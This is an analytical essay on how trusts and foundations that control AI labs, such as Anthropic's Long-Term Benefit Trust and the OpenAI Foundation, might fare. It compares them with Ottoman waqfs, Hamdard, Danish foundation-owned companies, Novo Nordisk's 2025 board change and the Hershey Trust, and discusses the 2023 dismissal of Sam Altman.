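Waqf founders wanted to provide prayers or soup forever, so Bursa's failure rate of 1.6 percent a year was a serious problem. An AI lab's trust may have a much shorter task. If the most important decisions about advanced AI come within the next ten or twenty years, a trust that lasted that long and then decayed would still have done most of its job. Even at that failure rate, 72 percent of trusts would survive twenty years. Rigid terms also matter less over a short period, because a purpose written in 2023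 is unlikely to become obsolete by 2035 the way an inn did when its caravan route was abandoned.

The risk of sudden override matters more. A yearly rate is a poor guide to it, because the risk is greatest when trustees use their power against someone strong. OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman for years, but when they used it in 2023, they could not keep him out. A survival count would have classed the institution as healthy until then.

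How often trustees prevail on important decisions would be a better measure than how long the trust lasts. Suppose that a lab's trustees have to refuse something important three times in twenty years, and that each time there is a 30 percent chance that investors, employees or a government will overrule them. The chance that they prevail all three times is 0.7^3, or 34 percent, even if the trust never closes. Waqf records contain little evidence of this kind. The closest is that Mamluk judges blocked most of the sultans' attempted seizures.

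The short horizon also makes delay valuable. If any change to Anthropic's trust took effect only after two years, the delay would cover a fifth of a decisive decade, though two years was a tiny part of a waqf's life. The delay would give trustees time to replace directors and the public time to object. It would also keep a badly designed trust in place for two more years, perhaps when it most needed quick correction, so it would be safer to delay only changes that weaken the trustees' powers.

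## Does the record apply to a trust that controls a company?

Waqf trustees managed property that could not leave. Hurrem Sultan's kitchen in Jerusalem would still have its villages and bath if a rent collector quit. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation hold votes over companies whose value lies largely in their staff, who can leave. Those companies must also raise money and keep up with rivals. These and other differences could make the waqf record too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to such trusts.

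| | Waqf | AI lab's trust or foundation | Effect on the lab's trustees |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they control | Land, buildings or money | Votes over a company whose staff can leave | Weaker |
| Money | Rent arrived without outside investors | The company has to keep raising capital | Weaker |
| Rivals | A fountain lost nothing when another opened | A lab that pauses may fall behind | Weaker, because restraint costs more |
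| Who notices a failure | People waiting for soup | Nobody in particular | Weaker |
| What a trustee can steal | Rents, leases and posts | At Anthropic, almost nothing | Stronger |
| Courts | Judges whom the ruler could dismiss | Independent judges | Stronger |
| Time needed | For ever | Perhaps ten or twenty years | Stronger |
| Changing the terms | Hard once the founder had died | Easier, because the founders are alive | Less rigid, but easier to capture |

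Waqf history probably overstates the risk that a lab's trustees will steal, be bound by obsolete instructions or lose everything to the state. It is a poor guide to how staff, capital and rivals weaken those trustees.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Three worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

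On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned that evening. Microsoft, which had promised the company about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, learned of the decision moments before the public did.

Over the weekend the directors talked to Altman about his return, then hired Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft responded by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. Almost all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. The directors also asked Dario Amodei whether he would merge Anthropic with OpenAI and run both, and he declined. Four days after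 the dismissal they agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

The directors still had their votes, but they gave in because they were about to control a company with almost no employees. Microsoft could have hired the staff, as it had offered to, since it had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the data centres OpenAI used. The employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis might have stopped the sale.

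The directors were partly responsible for this defeat. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the new board, blamed a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety, as Stokel-Walker notes. It found that the directors had acted within their authority, but hastily, without warning important investors or giving Altman a chance to respond. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Examples like this might have persuaded some of the staff if the directors had given them at the time.

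The OpenAI crisis shows that legal control over a lab gives trustees much less power than legal control over land, because the people they need can leave within a weekend. But one badly prepared dismissal doesn't show that employees always win. It also doesn't show how a lab's staff would behave in a dispute about safety, because OpenAI's employees had to choose between a popular boss and an unexplained accusation. Some of them might have chosen differently if the board had wanted to delay a model that the company's own researchers considered dangerous.

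That may change if AI systems come to do most of the research, as Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's business plan assumes. A lab would then depend more on its models and computers than on its staff. Legal control would matter more, as it did with land, because models can't resign. But the executives who run the models from day to day would also become harder to replace, because they would no longer need many other people's cooperation.

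### Hamdard: a waqf that makes medicine

Few waqfs have controlled a working business. Modern ones that hold shares, such as Turkey's Vehbi Koç Foundation, mostly own minority stakes and spend the dividends. The best-known exception is Hamdard Laboratories in India, which makes herbal medicines and the drink syrup Rooh Afza.

Hakim Hafiz Abdul Majid started Hamdard in 1906, and his widow and two sons turned it into a waqf in August 1948. One son moved to Pakistan that year, and Hamdard later bought his share for charity. The other, Abdul Hamid, ran the business for half a century. The deed let him change its terms, and in 1973 he rewrote much of it, citing Hamdard's growth and changes in tax law. His new terms allowed up to five trustees and made the founder's "senior most male descendant" among them chief trustee. A family council was to supervise the trustees and set the chief trustee's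 pay, but the chief trustee presided over the council.

Abdul Hamid died in 1999, and his elder son became chief trustee. That son died on 19 March 2015, and the next day his brother, Hammad Ahmed, announced that he was taking over. Three days later the dead man's son, Abdul Majeed, appointed himself to the same post and wrote to the banks. The two agreed to handle the banking together, but both still claimed to run Hamdard. In 2017 Hammad Ahmed sued for the passwords to the company's websites, email server and business software.

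The judges had to decide whether the post went to the most senior man in the whole family or passed down the elder son's line. A judge in Delhi favoured the uncle, and two appeal judges favoured the nephew. On 3 April 2019 India's Supreme Court sided with the uncle. Justice Hemant Gupta (2019), writing for the court in *Hammad Ahmed Vs Abdul Majeed*, reasoned that the founder had consistently given both sons' families an equal place. One copy of the deed lacked a full stop that appeared in the founder's declaration. Gupta treated the omission as a slip because the sentence made no sense without the full stop.

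The ruling settled only who should run Hamdard until a full trial, and by July the family was back before the court. According to LawText, the judges explained that the agreement to share duties covered banking, not management, and dismissed accusations of contempt. During Ramadan that year, Indian newspapers reported that Rooh Afza had disappeared from many shops. Some blamed the family quarrel, while the company blamed a shortage of ingredients.

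Hamdard is good evidence of what happens when trustees of a company disagree about who is in charge. It is weak evidence about waqf law, because the Delhi High Court held in 2011 that it was not a waqf under India's statute, despite its name, and Gupta accepted that finding. Anthropic's trustees don't inherit their seats, so they are unlikely to have this quarrel, but they could have a similar one if they replaced several directors and the chief executive refused to recognise the new board. At a lab, the equivalent of Hamdard's passwords would be the credentials that give access to the models. Hammad Ahmed waited nearly two years between suing and the Supreme Court's order, and a dispute over a dangerous model could not wait that long. The trust agreement could name in advance who holds the credentials during a dispute.

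### Companies owned by Danish foundations

Northern Europe has far more evidence, because foundations are the controlling owners of hundreds of companies there. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) describe these foundations as independent, self-governing bodies without owners. Typically, an entrepreneur irrevocably gives a company's shares to a foundation, whose charter requires the board to preserve the company and spend some of the dividends on research, art or social projects.

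The arrangement is most common in Denmark, where the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the shipping group Maersk and the brewer Carlsberg all have foundation owners. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen 2018) estimates that such companies employ 5 percent of Danish workers but account for half of the country's research and development and 70 percent of its stock-market value.

In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. The foundation-owned companies had less debt, and their managers left less often. They also seemed to last longer, with an estimated 30 percent surviving past age forty, compared with 10 percent of the others.

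That comparison is biased toward foundation-owned companies, because entrepreneurs often create the foundation some thirty years after starting the business, so a company that failed young could never have entered the group. A fairer test includes only companies that reached the age of thirty. By sixty, 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones had closed or merged, compared with 80 percent of the others. This works out at about 1.2 percent and 5.2 percent a year, respectively. Bursa's cash waqfs ended at a rate of about 1.6 percent a year.

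Even this test doesn't show that foundations make companies last longer. Foundation-owned companies did not close significantly less often than family-owned ones. Thomsen and colleagues also think it very likely that founders choose a foundation because it suits the kind of company they have already built, in which case the company's stability would be a reason for the foundation rather than a result of it.

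The evidence on profits is mixed. Thomsen's review of studies from several countries includes these findings:

| Companies studied | Finding |
|---|---|
| The 300 largest non-financial Danish companies, 1982–92 | No significant difference in returns |
| All foundation-owned Danish companies, 2000–12 | Large ones earned more than other large companies, and small ones less than other small companies |
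| The same Danish companies | Sales grew 4.8 percent a year, compared with 6.7 percent elsewhere |
| Danish companies that switched to a foundation owner | No measurable change compared with similar companies |
| German companies matched by size and industry | Lower return on equity |
| 52 changes in foundations' holdings of listed German companies | Share prices rose when foundations sold, but did not fall significantly when they bought |

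A company can do about as well under a foundation as under other owners, but it usually grows more slowly. Over twelve years, a company growing 4.8 percent a year becomes about 1.8 times as large, while one growing 6.7 percent becomes 2.2 times as large. A brewer can tolerate that gap, but an AI lab might find that its faster rivals were making the decisions its mission was supposed to influence.

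One likely reason for the slower growth is that foundations don't want to dilute their control by selling shares. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) adds that directors who gain nothing personally from profits may monitor managers less closely. Thomsen and colleagues conclude that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their growth from their own income. Anthropic, by contrast, will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

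Anthropic avoids part of this problem because it can sell any amount of stock without reducing the trust's power over the board. But its trustees then depend on investors' goodwill, unlike a Danish foundation with a profitable company. The share sale in November has reduced that dependence for a while, so the trustees are probably freer to resist investors now than they will be just before the company next needs a large sum.

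The Danish evidence has a bigger gap, because a Danish charter usually makes the company's survival the foundation's main goal, so the mission and the business rarely conflict. Anthropic's LTBT exists for the occasions when they do. Denmark therefore shows that a company can prosper for generations under an owner that doesn't need profit, but not that such an owner would give up profit, or endanger the company, to protect outsiders.

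### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds more than 25 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares and more than 70 percent of the votes, is the clearest recent example of an owner like this using its power. Jacobsen (2025) reported in *Novo Nordisk Chair Helge Lund and six other board members* that the company dismissed its chief executive in May 2025 because it was losing its lead in obesity drugs. The board and the foundation then argued over the pace of change, according to Fortune (2025).

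The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said that the directors wanted to add a few people with new skills and otherwise keep continuity, while the foundation wanted to replace much more of the board. On 21 October the chairman, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave. The foundation's candidates, led by Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over at a stockholders' meeting on 14 November (Nordic Life Science, *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*). Sørensen had once run the company and had chaired the foundation since 2018. He planned to stay for two or three years and find a successor.

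The foundation replaced most of a large company's board in 24 days. Anthropic's trust left one of its board seats empty for at least five months in 2026. Several things helped the foundation. It had candidates ready and gave its reasons in public. A drug company's patents and factories can't move to a competitor, and the four directors elected by Danish employees all stayed. The foundation's wealth also depended on the company, so it could tell other stockholders that it shared their interests.

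That last advantage limits what the episode proves. The foundation used its power to get the company growing again, which most investors would welcome. A trust that replaced a board to slow a company down would face investor opposition from the start. The new arrangement also has the weakness of OpenAI's overlapping boards, since Sørensen now chairs both the company and the foundation that supervises it. When the foundation proposed him, Deccan Herald noted that he did not count as an independent director.

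### The Hershey Trust tries to sell

Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, left control of his company to a trust that supports a boarding school for poor children. The trust held about 30 percent of the shares but more than 75 percent of the votes, because some of its shares carried extra votes. In 2002 its trustees decided that depending so heavily on one company was dangerous and that they should sell.

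When news of the proposed sale came out on 25 July, Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, whose office supervised charities, was running for governor. He sued to stop the sale, arguing that it would lead to layoffs in central Pennsylvania, and obtained a preliminary injunction. According to The Middle Market, the chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, and Nestlé and Cadbury together offered $10.5 billion. PLANSPONSOR's *Hershey Deal Melts Away* (2002) reported that the trustees rejected both bids in September after a ten-hour meeting. The share price fell to $65.

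In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) separated these price changes from ordinary stock market movements. They found that the plan to sell had raised the company's value by more than 25 percent and that canceling the sale had lowered it by nearly 12 percent. By their estimate, stopping the sale cost stockholders $2.7 billion, of which about $850 million would have belonged to the trust and its school.

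They concluded that the trustees had supervised the company badly. The trustees held three-quarters of the votes, so they could already have made the managers run it well, and a sale would then have added little. Their example of the harm comes from the boom after the Second World War, when Milton Hershey's successor rationed chocolate and built silos for a reserve of beans instead of expanding the factory. He worried that a rise in cocoa prices would hurt the children.

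The estimate rests on a single company, and Klick and Sitkoff accept that part of the price jump may have come from a buyer's willingness to overpay. The share price also reflected any savings from closing a plant, but not the workers' losses. If Fisher was right about layoffs, some of the $2.7 billion would have come at the town's expense. Klick and Sitkoff reply that Fisher's legal duty was to the children. By their figures, protecting the town cost the trust about $67,000 per Hershey resident.

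Fisher's intervention shows a risk of relying on public supervisors. An attorney general answers to local voters, who may care about something other than the charity's purpose. California's terms with OpenAI, for example, included a promise that the company would stay in the state, which is good for California but has no obvious connection with benefiting humanity.

The larger warning for Anthropic is about trustees who don't use their control. The Hershey trustees' votes protected the company's managers from any takeover, whether or not the trustees were paying attention. The votes of Anthropic's trust and co-founders also rule out a takeover. If the trustees are passive, Anthropic's executives will face less outside discipline than those of an ordinary company, with no benefit to the mission.

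### What the other owners have

| | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Hershey Trust | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the company | More than 25% | About 30% | About 26% | None |
| Control | More than 70% of votes | More than 75% of votes | Appoints the board | Elects four of seven directors |
| Money from the company | Dividends | Dividends | Can sell its shares | None |
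| Public supervisor | Denmark's Foundation Authority | Pennsylvania's attorney general | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | None |

Denmark's Foundation Authority can demand any information from a foundation and appoint an outside auditor or lawyer to investigate. Changes to the charter need its approval. It cannot interfere in business decisions, except unusual ones that could endanger the foundation's purpose, which also need its approval. It can replace the foundation's board, though it rarely does. No public body has any of these powers over the LTBT.

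On money and supervision, the OpenAI Foundation is clearly closer to the Danish model than Anthropic's trust is, but it differs in two important ways. Danish foundations exist to keep ownership of their companies, while the OpenAI Foundation can sell all its shares and still appoint the board, as Bracy and Aguilar pointed out. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Some Danish foundations share their whole board with the company, but Thomsen's review found better performance where the boards were more independent.

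The Danish studies are more reassuring about Anthropic's trustees choosing their own successors. Foundations whose boards chose their own members did no worse financially than those with boards appointed by outsiders, and perhaps slightly better. But a public authority supervised those boards, and profits are much easier to measure than loyalty to a mission.

American law has discouraged foundations of this kind since 1969, when Congress limited a private foundation and its insiders to 20 percent of a company's voting stock. The tax on any excess starts at 10 percent and can rise to 200 percent. The limit doesn't cover public charities, the category under which OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns. Congress feared that a foundation's managers would become so absorbed in the business that they neglected the charity. Joel Fleishman, a scholar of philanthropy, thought this was a poor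 reason for the limit, because a large foundation can employ separate people for each job. But OpenAI's boards overlap, which is the arrangement that worried Congress.

### Should trustees have money at stake?

The best argument for Anthropic's design is that the LTBT and its trustees lose nothing when they say no to the company, even if its value falls as a result. If delaying a new model cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the OpenAI Foundation would lose $13 billion at the October 2025 valuation, more than half of the $25 billion it has promised to charitable work. Its directors could sincerely believe that the money would do more good than the delay. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said of directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

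A financial stake does encourage some kinds of caution. An owner with $130 billion in one company has good reason to prevent an accident that would ruin it, but that reason covers only harm that also hurts the company. Hershey's managers were careful about the price of cocoa because it affected the trust's dividends, but that incentive would not have made them careful about a danger to strangers.

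The argument against Anthropic's design is that trustees with no money at stake also have less reason to pay attention. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* makes this point about foundation boards, and Klick and Sitkoff think it explains Hershey. Thomsen answers that directors also care about their reputation and come to identify with the organisation's goals. At a lab, however, reputation would give trustees mixed incentives. The public would blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent, but few people would thank them for preventing one, and many would blame them for a delay that turned out to be unnecessary.

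The LTBT also has no income to pay for its own engineers, lawyers or safety tests, and it can't offer the company money when investors threaten to withdraw. When its trustees ask stockholders to accept a delay, they can't say that the trust will share the losses, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation could.

The case for trustees without a stake is stronger for decisions about releasing dangerous models, because a stake does the most harm there. Anthropic could fix the trust's lack of money without giving it a stake, by paying for an endowment that the trustees invest outside the AI industry. A fund of $500 million that spent 4 percent a year would provide $20 million for staff, lawyers and outside tests, and would cost less than half a percent of what Anthropic expected to keep from its share offering. The gift would have to be irrevocable, so that executives could not cut it during a dispute.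 The agreement should also forbid the trustees to spend the money on grants or on raising their own pay, since the surpluses of Istanbul's great waqfs went largely to people the founders had never meant to support.
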